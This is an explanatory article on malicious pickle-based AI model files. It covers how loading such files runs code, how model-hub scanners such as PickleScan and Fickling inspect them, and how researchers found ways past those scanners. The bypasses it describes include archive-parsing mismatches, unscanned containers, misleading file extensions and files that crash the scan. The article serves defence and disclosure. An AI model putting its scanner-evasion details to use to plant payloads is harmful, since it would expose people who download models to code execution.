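# Scanner evasion in malicious model files: how payloads pass malware detectors and how defenders respond

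## How loading a model file can run code

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them. People share models as files, often through public sites called hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Some model files contain little besides the numbers. Others are small programs that the recipient's computer runs to rebuild the model. Whoever writes such a program can add a payload, which is a set of harmful instructions that might copy passwords or open a connection to the attacker's machine.

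Model hubs check uploads with static scanners, which inspect a model file without running it. Attackers and security researchers have found bypasses, which let a harmful file pass a scanner and still run when somebody loads it. Defenders patch the scanners, and they have also built loaders that refuse most instructions and isolated environments for testing files. Most of this activity concerns pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, whose files are programs by design.

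### What a model file holds

A neural network stores its numbers in tensors, which are arrays with a shape (such as three rows by four columns) and a numeric type. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, gathers a model's tensors into a "state dict", an ordered dictionary that maps names to tensors. The state dict for a layer that normalises three features has five entries: a weight, a bias, a running mean and a running variance, each containing three numbers, and a counter.

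Those numbers are no use without the model's structure, meaning which layers there are and what each one computes, and that structure is defined in Python code. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2017), a manual page last updated in October 2025, recommends saving only the state dict and loading it into a model that the recipient's own code has already built. But the same save command accepts nearly any Python object, including a complete model. Saving the complete model is tempting because one line of code saves it along with its settings, its label names and whatever else the developer attached to it, and one more line loads it all back.

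Python's *pickle* module makes this possible. According to its manual page, pickle can represent an extremely large number of Python types, many of them with no effort from the programmer. JSON, a common text format for data, can by default represent only some built-in types and no custom classes. Pickle also preserves sharing between objects. In an example from PyTorch, a programmer saves a tensor of the numbers 1 to 9 together with a second tensor that is a view of the even ones. After loading, doubling the numbers in the second tensor still changes the first.

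Pickle records a function or class by its module and its name within that module, without saving its code. Python's manual describes this as deliberate, so that a developer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects created with an older version. It also means that a loader, the program that turns the file back into a working model, has to look up each name on the recipient's machine and import whatever it finds there.

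### The pickle machine, step by step

Comments in Python's source code define a pickle as a program for a virtual machine, a simple computer that Python simulates. The machine has a stack, where instructions add and remove values from the top, and a memo, a set of numbered slots that store values for reuse. It has no loops, conditional branches or arithmetic. It executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches a STOP instruction, and the value then on top of the stack is the loaded object. Pickle has no official specification, as *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) points out, so the programs that ship with Python define the format.

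A class can control how its objects are converted into these simple instructions by supplying a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to give it. *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), the design document for a revision of pickle, specifies that on loading, Python calls that function with those arguments to create the first version of the object. Further instructions may then fill in its contents.

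Take an ordered dictionary with two entries, "weight" at 0.5 and "bias" at 0.1. Leaving out some bookkeeping, its pickle runs like this:

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, followed by the names `collections` and `OrderedDict` | Imports the module and fetches the class of that name | the class |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty list of arguments | the class, no arguments |
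| REDUCE | Takes both off and calls the class with those arguments | an empty ordered dictionary |
| MARK | Adds a marker | the dictionary, marker |
| Four instructions that add values | Adds "weight", 0.5, "bias" and 0.1 | the dictionary, marker, four values |
| SETITEMS | Moves everything above the marker into the dictionary as pairs | the full dictionary |
| STOP | Hands over the top of the stack | empty |

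A real state dict has tensors where this one has plain numbers. Loading the file rebuilds each tensor in the same way, by importing one of PyTorch's functions by name and calling it with the shape and other details. Even a harmless PyTorch file is therefore full of imports and calls, so their presence doesn't show that a file is malicious.

The danger comes from the instructions in the first and third rows, GLOBAL and REDUCE. GLOBAL accepts any module and any name in it. *Sour Pickles* (Slaviero, 2011) notes that the loading program need not have imported the module beforehand, because the machine searches everything Python can find on the computer. REDUCE then calls whatever was fetched, with arguments that also come from the file. A function or class that a pickle can import and call this way is a callable, and Python's standard library contains callables that delete files, open network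 connections or run operating system commands. If an attacker replaces `OrderedDict` with one of those names and the empty list with a suitable argument, the machine will carry out the call just as it did before, because it does not check whether a callable belongs in a model.

The pickle machine cannot loop or branch, but the functions it calls can, and some of Python's built-in functions will run any Python source text they receive. Checking the loaded object for tampering is too late, because the call has already happened by the time there is an object to check. The object may also show no sign of tampering. Slaviero describes how an attacker can insert instructions into an existing pickle so that it still produces the original object, and the model loads and works.

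Importing and calling are the main dangers, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts altering an object as a sensitive operation. The SETITEMS instruction in the table does this harmlessly. Another instruction, BUILD, restores an object's saved state, and if the object's class has its own method for restoring state, BUILD calls that method. A pickle can also alter objects that it imported rather than created, so it can change parts of the running Python program outside the model.

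### The ZIP file around the pickle

A file that PyTorch saves today is not a bare pickle. Since version 1.6 the save command has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive, and PyTorch's manual lists what goes into it:

- `data.pkl`, the pickle of the saved object, without the bulk numbers
- `data/`, a folder with one file of raw numbers for each block of tensor storage
- `byteorder`, a note of the order in which the saving computer arranged the bytes of each number
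- `version`, a version number

The loader opens the archive and finds `data.pkl`, then the pickle machine runs it. When the pickle refers to a block of numbers, the loader fetches the matching file from `data/`. Nearly all the bytes in a large model are in that folder and are inert, so the part that can do harm may be a few kilobytes in a file of many gigabytes.

PyTorch's loader still opens files in the format it used before ZIP archives, according to an older manual page. Qin and colleagues also mention pickles inside TAR archives and compressed GZ files. They call a model "pickle-based" if loading it means interpreting at least one pickle, whatever the outer file format. This definition is sensible because the file extension alone doesn't show whether loading a model involves a pickle, and a scanner has to find the same pickle the loader will.

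### Formats that store only numbers

The alternative is to leave instructions out of the file. The best-known format that does this is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. According to Docs.rs' *Safetensors*, the documentation of the format's code library, the first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, numeric type, and shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The raw data follows the header.

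In this format, the "weight" tensor of the small normalising layer, three numbers of four bytes each, would have the type F32, the shape [3] and the positions 0 and 12. The "bias" tensor would run from 12 to 24. To load the file, a program reads the length, parses the header and copies out the bytes between each pair of positions. It never looks up a name among Python's modules, so the file has no place for a function call. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format also caps the header at 100 megabytes so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the computer's memory.

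Hugging Face and two AI developers, EleutherAI and Stability AI, paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. But Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) records that the accompanying tool for converting PyTorch files was open to arbitrary code execution. A converter has to read the old file before it can write the new one, and reading a pickle the ordinary way runs it.

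A safetensors file cannot hold a custom object, so the recipient needs the model's code from somewhere else. Usually that is an established library. For new designs, it may be Python files that the publisher uploads next to the weights and that the recipient agrees to run by setting `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined around 45,000 repositories with such custom code across five hubs (a repository is one publisher's folder for a model). They treat this code as a separate danger from pickle. Safetensors does not prevent it, because a repository can hold safe weights beside a harmful script.

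Some model formats are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) write that two widely used formats, TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX, permit operations an attacker could abuse in specific settings, though they knew of no real attacks. They also write that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

### Who attacks whom

An unvetted publisher uploads a malicious model file. When a stranger downloads and loads it, the payload runs, even if they never query the model. The payload has the same access to files and passwords as any other program the stranger starts. The attack does not exploit a software flaw in the usual sense, because pickle is working as designed.

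Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways a malicious file can reach a victim. An attacker can copy a well-known model, add a payload and publish the result as an improved version. An attacker can also hijack a respected publisher's account and replace the real file, so that the download counts and verified badges people rely on make the malicious file look trustworthy. Or the attacker can alter the file in a mirror or a local cache. They were writing about custom code, but each route works as well for a pickle.

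Kellas and colleagues use a threat model that most work on scanners shares. The attacker controls the pickle and wants to run Python code on the victim's machine, either during loading or slightly later, for instance by replacing one of the model's methods so that the payload runs when that method is first called. They exclude attacks that tamper with the weights to make the model give bad answers, which run no code on loading. They also assume that the victim's copy of PyTorch is genuine.

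Loading a malicious file does not always run its payload. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default limited a pickle to a short list of approved callables, but some libraries turn this limit off because their own models need more.

### Two decades of warnings

Python's developers knew about this very early. In a bug-tracker discussion from November 2001, *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, the developer Jeremy Hylton wrote that, as far as he could tell, the original requirements for pickle did not include safely loading a file from an untrusted source. The Python 2.2 manual warned against loading pickles from untrusted sources. A footnote in its *Security* chapter said that Python's own module for handling web cookies would by default try to unpickle any cookie a visitor sent, and called this "a huge security hole".

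Until 2003, Python's unpickler refused to call functions that nobody had marked as safe for unpickling. Van Rossum and Peters removed this safeguard, arguing that no one had done the audit needed to show that it worked and that known bugs made it easy to get around. They wrote that it gave "a false sense of security" and that people were better off knowing the format was insecure. They replaced it with a warning, and the current manual still has one.

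Kellas and colleagues date wider publicity about the danger of loading pickles to 2011, when Slaviero presented *Sour Pickles* at the Black Hat security conference. Slaviero kept meeting developers who did not know about the problem or did not believe that anyone could access their pickles. According to Slaviero, the most common weakness was a program that accepted a pickle directly from an untrusted party, such as a server reading one from a client. An attacker could also alter a pickle in transit between two honest parties or in storage. Model hubs fit the first pattern, although their users deliberately download pickles from strangers.

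PyTorch's developers understood at least the engineering trade-offs when they adopted pickle. PyTorch's predecessor, written in Lua, had its own file format. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?* explains that relying on pickle gave the new library robust saving that followed Python's standards, but less control. The reply also considers usability and compatibility with Lua. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) brought the old warning about pickle to machine learning, stating that there is no guaranteed way to load an untrusted pickle safely.

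### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues measured how common pickle models were on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last measurement, from March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 qualifying repositories contained a pickle model. Repositories with pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million at the start. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickles.

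The 2.1 billion figure may overstate how often people use pickle files. About 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that offered the same model in both pickle and safetensors, often because the publisher had converted the model and left the old file in place. Someone who downloads from such a repository may never use the pickle file. The remainder, over 400 million downloads a month, is a firmer number because those repositories had no safetensors version.

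In a newer count, Qin and colleagues found a much lower share. Of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based models. They also counted more strictly. When Hugging Face had no valid scan result for a suspicious-looking file, they tested whether loading it required pickle, and they excluded 580 of 10,125 files as a result.

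The 44.9% and 9.3% figures cover different sets of repositories, so they don't show a fall over one year. Kellas and colleagues counted every popular repository, whatever its age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. The stricter test excluded too few files to account for much of the gap. More likely, most people who publish a model now choose another format, while the older files stay where they are. Publishers of the new pickles include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these files has 7.2 million downloads a month.

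## What a model scanner does, from upload to verdict

A hub that banned pickle would lose many of its most popular models, so Hugging Face accepts pickle files and scans them. Its documentation page *Pickle Scanning* says finding a format everyone is happy with and moving to it will take some time.

We can see how a static scanner works by following a harmless checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, through each step. A user named Pyke uploaded one to the Hugging Face repository *1*. It is a 183-kilobyte file called `pytorch_model.bin` that holds a tiny version of the language model BART.

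### One checkpoint, step by step

The repository also contains a settings file and a version-control file, so the scanner first has to identify which files might be pickles, usually by their extensions. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models*, a manual page for one commercial scanner, lists `.pkl`, `.pickle` and `.dat` among the extensions for plain pickles, and `.bin`, `.pt`, `.pth` and `.ckpt` for PyTorch files. A scanner that uses extensions relies on the uploader to name the file in the usual way.

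Next the scanner opens the container. If the checkpoint is in PyTorch's current format, the scanner looks for `data.pkl` inside the ZIP archive and skips the folder of raw numbers. PickleScan, the open-source scanner behind Hugging Face's pickle check, reports each finding's location as a path into the archive, such as `pytorch_model.bin:archive/data.pkl`. Attackers have found ways to make the scanner and the loader interpret the archive's contents differently.

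The scanner then reads the pickle's instructions without running them. Hugging Face uses `pickletools.genops`, a function in Python's standard library that lists each instruction in a pickle with its argument. When the scanner reaches GLOBAL followed by `collections` and `OrderedDict`, it records the two names, whereas the pickle machine would import the class. A scanner that expects a complete, valid pickle can fail on a damaged one, even though the pickle machine may run the payload before it reaches the damage.

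From the list of instructions, the scanner collects every callable that the pickle imports. This is simple with GLOBAL, where the names are part of the instruction. Newer pickles use STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the names from the stack, so the scanner has to work out which pieces of text will be there at that moment. PyTorch's save command still defaults to an older version of pickle that uses GLOBAL, as the security firm Checkmarx points out in *Free Hugs*. The BART checkpoint has three imports:

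- `collections.OrderedDict`, the dictionary that holds the named tensors
- `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, the function that rebuilds each tensor
- `torch.HalfStorage`, the class for blocks of 16-bit numbers

Static scanning relies on this step because a pickle can only refer to functions by name. Even an attacker who puts Python source text in the file has to import something to execute it, so Hugging Face expects a malicious file always to leave a trace in its imports. An imported name identifies what the pickle calls first, but it is little help in predicting what that callable will do with its arguments or what else it will call.

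PickleScan compares each name with an allowlist of harmless callables and a denylist of dangerous ones, and treats a callable on neither list as suspicious. All three of the checkpoint's imports are routine in PyTorch files.

Finally, the scanner turns these comparisons into a verdict and displays it. PickleScan prints a short report when run on a user's own computer. *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the tool's page on PyPI (the public index of Python packages), shows an example in which the scan of a demonstration model finds an import of `eval`, a built-in function that executes Python expressions. The summary counts one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous import, and has no line for suspicious imports.

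PickleScan also returns a number that other programs can act on: 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it did, and 2 if the scan failed. An automated system that rejects files only on a 1 will let through files whose scans failed.

On Hugging Face, the checkpoint gets a "Safe" label, with its three imports listed underneath. Some files have no label, which doesn't mean they passed. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a missing label can mean that the scan is waiting, is under way, or ended in an error.

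### Four scanners and their lists

Publicly available alternatives to PickleScan include ModelScan from the security company Protect AI, Fickling from Trail of Bits, and ModelAudit from Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems. They differ in how many formats they cover and how they treat unclassified callables.

| Scanner | Formats | How it judges a file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Pickle, PyTorch archives, NumPy arrays | Denylist and allowlist, with unknown callables in between | Dangerous, suspicious or harmless |
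| ModelScan | Pickle and formats derived from it, Keras H5, TensorFlow SavedModel | Denylist | Critical, high, medium or low |
| Fickling | Pickle and PyTorch | Allowlist | Import permitted, or loading stops |
| ModelAudit | Pickle, PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX, GGUF and dozens more | Rules for dangerous calls and known software flaws | Severity levels up to critical |

Protect AI advertises *ModelScan* as the first tool to support several model formats. Scanning formats other than pickle matters partly because models made with Keras, a library for building neural networks, can include a Lambda layer, which runs whatever Python code its author wrote. ModelAudit covers the most formats and also looks for other kinds of problems. A sample report from Promptfoo flags a pickle's call to an operating system function and, separately, a known flaw in older versions of PyTorch that affects the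 model. ModelAudit can also search a model for passwords and keys left in by accident.

ModelScan's four levels grade something different from PickleScan's three. According to ModelScan's PyPI description, its levels rank unsafe code that the scanner has found. There is no obvious level for a callable the scanner doesn't recognize, which is the hardest case for any scanner.

A scanner that uses a denylist passes any callable that isn't on the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that a denylist can never be enough, because a complete one would have to cover dangerous imports from virtually every Python library. Researchers have repeatedly found harmful functions missing from these lists. The advantage of a denylist is that a model using an obscure but harmless library raises no alarm, and when the scanner does raise one, it can name a specific function that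 someone had a reason to list.

An allowlist treats the unknown callable as unsafe. For Fickling's list, Trail of Bits set four conditions that a callable has to meet:

- It cannot execute code or lead to code execution in any form.
- It cannot read or set the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to ones already loaded.
- It cannot start another round of unpickling or similar loading, even indirectly.

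Trail of Bits then went through 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and added the innocuous imports it found to the list. A short list covered most of the files, because popular models mostly use the same few callables. In the company's own benchmark, Fickling caught every malicious file and correctly passed 99% of the clean ones. The pass rate is probably lower for less popular models, because the list and the clean test files both came from public Hugging Face repositories. A model from a niche library is more likely to contain an import that nobody has reviewed.

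PickleScan uses both a denylist and an allowlist, according to the project's contributor guide on GitHub. If a file imports a callable that is on neither list, PickleScan gives the file a milder flag than it would for a denylisted import and leaves the user to judge. Writers often describe the tool as a plain denylist, including Kellas and colleagues and a researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'*. That description is fair insofar as only the denylist produces the firmest verdict.

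Hugging Face has also suggested a stricter scheme, in which a file would list the permitted imports and the hub would flag as dangerous any model that imported anything else. To keep the list manageable, one line could permit a whole library, such as NumPy, the standard package for numerical arrays. Permitting whole libraries would give up much of the protection, because Trail of Bits' conditions apply to individual callables, and a large library contains many that nobody has checked against them.

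### What Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face first wrote its own internal tool for scanning pickles and later contributed to the PickleScan project. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists the pickle check as one of five scans the hub now runs, along with ClamAV, Protect AI's Guardian, JFrog's scanner and VirusTotal.

ClamAV is a free, general-purpose antivirus program that Hugging Face runs on every file each time somebody commits a change to a repository. In August 2025 Cisco, which develops ClamAV, announced an update that detects dangerous loading instructions in common model files such as `.pt` and `.pkl`, along with an agreement to scan every public file on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's documentation page on pickle scanning still carries an outdated statement that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits.

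Guardian joined in October 2024, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. It checks files in public repositories for threats including malicious pickle and Keras content. It also uses reports from bug hunters whom Protect AI pays, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. Protect AI now belongs to the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose *Understanding Model Security Rules* documents a model scanner with sample code that still uses the name "guardian".

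JFrog, which sells tools for managing software, added its scanner in March 2025. PickleScan checks only the names of the imports, while JFrog's scanner extracts the embedded code, decompiles it and examines how it uses each function. The goal is fewer false positives, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. But this kind of analysis can also miss a real attack if the scanner wrongly judges the code to be harmless.

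VirusTotal instead relies on a very large database of files that antivirus programs have already examined. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025), the companies' joint announcement, explains that the hub sends VirusTotal no file contents. It compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with the database and displays any earlier result. The check takes little computation and works well against re-uploaded files already known to be malicious. But changing a single byte produces a different hash, so a newly made payload has no record to match.

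The five scan results beside a file are not fully independent. After Checkmarx reported functions missing from PickleScan's denylist, ModelScan's developers copied PickleScan's corrections into their own tool. VirusTotal (2025) said it was adding support for both PickleScan and ModelScan. A function missing from one of these lists may well be missing from another, so several clean results provide less reassurance than the same number of independent results would.

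Scanning varies across other hubs. Pradhan and colleagues report that OpenCSG, for example, uses a closed-source scanner called Gentel, so outsiders cannot inspect its rules. A model page without a warning means little unless the hub states which scans it runs, because an unscanned file looks the same as one that passed.

### What a flag does to a download

When Hugging Face flags a file as unsafe, it displays a warning but leaves the file available. Its test repository, *unsafe-model*, shows a banner saying that the model has one file "scanned as unsafe". The file is still listed below the banner, with its one import, `exec`, and a link labelled "How to fix it?". PickleScan's test instructions for developers include an ordinary download command for fetching its infected demonstration model from Hugging Face.

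The warning is also easy to miss. Trail of Bits describes it as "a little tag" next to the file, which helps people browsing the hub, but many users never see the file list because they load models by name in Python.

Companies that want to block flagged files have to do it themselves, usually with a proxy, a server between their developers and the hub. JFrog (2025) sells one that blocks models it considers high-risk. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives a sample rule for another, which refuses any model that Hugging Face's scan did not mark "SAFE". Both companies profit from the hub's decision to warn rather than block, but their products do provide protection that the hub doesn't. For users without such protection, the warning helps only if they take it seriously.

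### A harmless model with a warning

The model `ner-english-fast` finds the names of people, places and organisations in English text. It belongs to flair, an established language-processing library, and people have downloaded the model more than a million times. Kellas and colleagues found that Hugging Face flagged some of the model's imports as suspicious.

The researchers checked whether the warning was justified by reviewing the pickle's operations by hand, then reading flair's source code to see whether the library's models would be expected to perform them. The model was harmless. Few users could have done this work, and the researchers point out that it would take a lot of effort for every user to repeat it for every model.

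This model is hard to scan because of its imports. The first version on Hugging Face's *ner-english-fast* page has 21, compared with three in the BART checkpoint and one in the malicious-looking test file in *unsafe-model*. Seven of the 21 come from PyTorch, five from flair itself, and the rest from NumPy, Python's standard library and gensim, another language-processing library. The publisher saved whole Python objects along with the numbers, and each class needs its own import.

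Hugging Face labels that first version "Unsafe", which is stronger than "suspicious". The likely cause is `builtins.getattr`, a Python function that takes an object and a name and returns the object's attribute with that name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function without importing that function directly, but ordinary models use it too. In an example from JFrog, a harmless image-recognition model calls `getattr` to fetch a layer's `forward` method, which does the layer's calculations. A scanner that checks only for the name `getattr` cannot distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones.

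A related flair model, *ner-english*, is a milder case. After an update that removed gensim, the pickle on its Hugging Face page has six imports and neither a "Safe" nor an "Unsafe" label, though the page still offers advice on fixing it. Five of the imports are from PyTorch or Python's standard library. The sixth is `flair.data.Dictionary`, a class there is little reason to include in a general-purpose list. Publishers can evidently reduce the warnings on their own models by saving fewer kinds of object, but they have to know that the saved objects are the cause.

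Many do not. In the forum thread *Why is my .pkl flagged as unsafe?*, a user had trained a model to tell llamas from alpacas as an exercise for a machine-learning course by fast.ai. The user was certain that the file contained no malicious code and asked why the hub had flagged it. Another user replied that the file for one of the course's main tutorials had the same label. A third concluded that Hugging Face was phasing out pickle files. According to JFrog, the course's library, fastai, uses `getattr` legitimately, which may explain the flags.

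JFrog examined all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. It counted over 28,000 models marked suspicious, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that so many warnings lead users to ignore the label. JFrog was launching a competing scanner at the time, and it judged for itself which files were harmless. But Hugging Face accepted that there was a problem and announced its partnership with JFrog as a way of "reducing alert fatigue".

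Even a good scanner would produce mostly false alarms if malicious files were rare enough. Suppose that one pickle in 1,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches every malicious file but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 files, it would flag 100 malicious files and 999 harmless ones, so about nine warnings in ten would be false. A figure like JFrog's 96% therefore does not by itself show that a scanner is poor. But it does mean that a user who ignores a warning will usually come to no harm, which makes the next warning easier to ignore.

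A real threat can get the same label as harmless models. JFrog found a Keras model called `vgg16_light` with a Lambda layer that opened the Windows calculator, a standard way to show that an attacker could run any command. Hugging Face had marked it only as suspicious, as it had thousands of harmless models with Lambda layers.

### The case for leaving some files to the user

For a hub with millions of models, the mixed scheme is better than a pure denylist or a pure allowlist, even with warning fatigue. A pure denylist would give `flair.data.Dictionary`, which nobody had checked, the same clean result as `OrderedDict`, and would also pass an attacker's newly discovered function. A pure allowlist would condemn both, putting the flair models in the same category as a file that steals passwords. Checkmarx says allowlists that users can extend are the only way to vet every callable, but concedes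 that it is hard to make a safe allowlist flexible enough for the variety of models people share.

A mark that means "unknown" is at least accurate, and some users can act on it. Flair's own classes have an innocent explanation when they appear in the list for a flair model, but they would be odd in a model described as needing only PyTorch. Hugging Face relies on users to make this kind of judgement. It says in its documentation that the scan is not foolproof, that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, and that users are responsible for checking whether something is safe.

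That is a lot to ask of a student on a first course, and reading the import list is no substitute for the code review that Kellas and colleagues carried out. The scheme suits organisations better, because a security team can review a model once for the whole company. Cloudsmith's sample rule, for example, would stop `ner-english` because it lacks a "Safe" mark, and the team could then review it. Fickling similarly lets a user who has established that a blocked file is harmless add its imports to the allowlist, so that later files with the same imports load without another review.

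## Files that the scanner reads differently from the loader

If a static scanner reads a model file differently from the loader, it can miss a payload that the loader will run. Even a complete list of dangerous callables doesn't help in that case, because the scanner never compares the harmful import with the list. According to JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), PickleScan is effective only if it interprets files exactly as PyTorch would.

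Some malicious files get past the scanner because the loader can open an archive format, compression scheme or file extension that the scanner cannot. Others get past because they are malformed in a way that stops the scanner, while a loader that tolerates the error keeps reading and runs the payload.

### Why one archive can have two readings

A scanner has to unpack PyTorch's ZIP archive before it can read the pickle inside. *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* (Larson, 2025), written for the Python Software Foundation, explains that this is harder than it looks because an archive is more like a list of instructions for a file system than a bundle of files. The ZIP format dates from 1989, when people split large archives across floppy disks, and it still has a field for the number of the disk that holds each file.

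ZIP also describes each file twice. A short header comes directly before the file's data, and a table at the end of the archive, called the central directory, lists all the files and their positions. The two descriptions should match, but a faulty or malicious program can write an archive in which they don't. A program may also add a new version of a file without removing the old one, which leaves a valid archive containing two files with the same name and different contents. ZIP readers follow different rules for handling these cases.

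The ZIP specification is too imprecise to settle how every archive should be read, according to *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a tool that gives the same archives to many ZIP readers and compares the results. Among 50 readers in 19 programming languages, almost every pair disagreed about at least one archive. The researchers sorted the disagreements into 14 types, ten of them new, and used them to get past email security filters and to tamper with signed software.

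A scanner that uses a different ZIP reader from the loader's is therefore likely to read some files differently. PickleScan and ModelScan both relied on Python's standard `zipfile` module, whereas PyTorch has its own customised reader.

The same problem has affected ordinary software packages. Larson describes a flaw in uv, a Python package installer, that made it extract some ZIP archives differently from Python's other tools. A malware scanner built on those tools could have passed a package without examining some of the files that uv would install.

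### Pickles in containers the scanner does not open

*The Art of Hide and Seek*, an August 2025 preprint by Liu, Meng and colleagues that appeared at the USENIX Security conference a year later, tried to map every route from a model file to a pickle. The researchers began with 43 machine-learning frameworks in the catalogue of Protect AI's bug bounty programme for model files. For each framework, they listed the official functions for loading a model. They then used CodeQL, a tool for searching source code, to trace every chain of function calls from those functions to Python's pickle loader.

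Some chains cross from one framework into another. Keras, for example, can call NumPy's loader, which in turn can load a pickle. To catch such cases, the researchers repeated the search with loaders like PyTorch's `torch.load` as additional endpoints. They found chains in five frameworks:

- NumPy
- Joblib, a library for saving Python objects
- PyTorch
- TensorFlow and Keras, which they counted together
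- NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building AI models

They also checked the other frameworks by hand in case the search had missed something.

Next they read the code along each chain, looking for steps such as unpacking or decompression between the file and the pickle. They built 22 working test files, one for each route they found. The shortest route is a plain pickle file, and the longest go through three layers of compression and archiving.

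The extra layers have practical purposes. An archive keeps a model's weights and settings together, and compression makes a multi-gigabyte file quicker to download. Frameworks also still read formats they no longer write, so that people can open old models. But each of these features adds loading code that a scanner has to match.

To test the scanners, Liu and colleagues put the same payload at the end of every route. They chose the one that was easiest to detect, a direct call to `os.system`, which runs operating system commands and which scanners have long treated as dangerous. If a scanner missed it, the likely reason was that the scanner had not reached the pickle. (The team also searched for dangerous functions that the scanners' lists lacked, which is a separate weakness.)

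The tests covered PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, Hugging Face's own pickle scan and Protect AI's scanner, which also runs on Hugging Face. Nineteen of the 22 routes got past all four. Protect AI's scanner did best, but it covered only three routes, and not all of those completely. A scanner could handle one framework's ZIP archives and still miss a pickle inside another's.

That result counts routes, so it does not measure the share of model files that scanners miss. A rarely used route counts as much as an ordinary PyTorch archive, which the scanners do open. Twelve of the 22 routes come from the same six compression schemes, each counted once on its own and once inside an outer archive, so a single missing feature in a scanner can account for many of the 19 misses.

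An attacker, though, needs only one route that the scanner misses. The main constraint is that the victim has to load the file with a framework that supports that route. This rules out some victims, but the attacker can say on the model's page which library to use, as honest publishers do.

In December 2025, the researchers also checked whether popular models used these tricks by extracting the pickles from Hugging Face's 100 most downloaded models and comparing the imports with the hub's scan results. They found no unscannable routes and no files built to crash a scanner. This is reassuring about those 100 models, but a newly uploaded malicious file would probably not be among them.

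A scanner's developers can close a coverage gap by adding support for the missing container, as Protect AI did after the researchers reported their findings. A framework's developers can instead remove the route, as the Keras team did for one kind of nested archive in version 3.9.0. Removing it protects people whatever scanner they use, but only once they install the new version.

### When the file extension misleads the scanner

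A scanner can also fail to recognise a file in a format it supports. *Bypassing picklescan*, by Sonatype, a company that sells tools for checking open-source software, describes one such flaw, CVE-2025-1889. PickleScan used file extensions to decide which files inside a PyTorch archive were pickles, so it could miss a second, harmful pickle with an unusual extension. PyTorch would still load that file. PickleScan had fixed this by version 0.0.23.

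JFrog found a related flaw, CVE-2025-10155, in how PickleScan handled the outer file. If the file had an extension common for PyTorch models, such as `.bin`, PickleScan called its PyTorch parser. This parser failed if the file was a plain pickle, and PickleScan then returned an error without trying its ordinary pickle parser. The extension did not affect PyTorch's loader, which identifies a file's format from its contents.

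Corgea's *Picklescan Bypass is Possible via File Extension Mismatch* reproduces the advisory, which includes a test on a known malicious model. PickleScan correctly reported a dangerous import of `exec` when the file had its original extension, but produced only an error when the same file had a PyTorch extension.

The advisory recommended that PickleScan always try an ordinary pickle scan, regardless of the file's extension or the PyTorch parser's result. This is a sound rule for scanners in general, because the uploader chooses the extension. A scanner can use the extension to decide which parser to try first, but should not use it to rule out the others.

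### Files that stop the scan

Python programs report a problem by raising an exception, which ends the current task unless the surrounding code catches it. Stopping at a damaged file is sensible for most programs but risky for a scanner, because the loader may be able to read past the damage.

Sonatype reported two flaws of this kind in PickleScan. *CVE-2025-1944* describes the first, which involved the two places where a ZIP archive records a file's name. If the names differ, Python's `zipfile` module raises an exception, which ended PickleScan's scan. PyTorch ignores the difference and loads the model. PickleScan was built on the mistaken assumption that PyTorch couldn't open an archive that Python couldn't.

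Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1945* concerns flags in the ZIP header, single bits that describe how the archive stores a file. Certain flags made `zipfile` raise an exception but had no effect on PyTorch's loader. Sonatype recommended that PickleScan examine every file in an archive regardless of its flags. More generally, a scanner should not use a label written by the attacker to decide whether to examine the contents, unless the loader also acts on that label.

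For both flaws, Sonatype suggested a more tolerant ZIP reader, and by August 2025 PickleScan had a relaxed version of Python's ZIP reader. This version still checked each file's checksum, a number calculated from the contents that reveals accidental damage, and the scan stopped if the checksum was wrong. The standard build of PyTorch skips this check, so it still loaded the model. JFrog reported this difference between scanner and loader as CVE-2025-10156.

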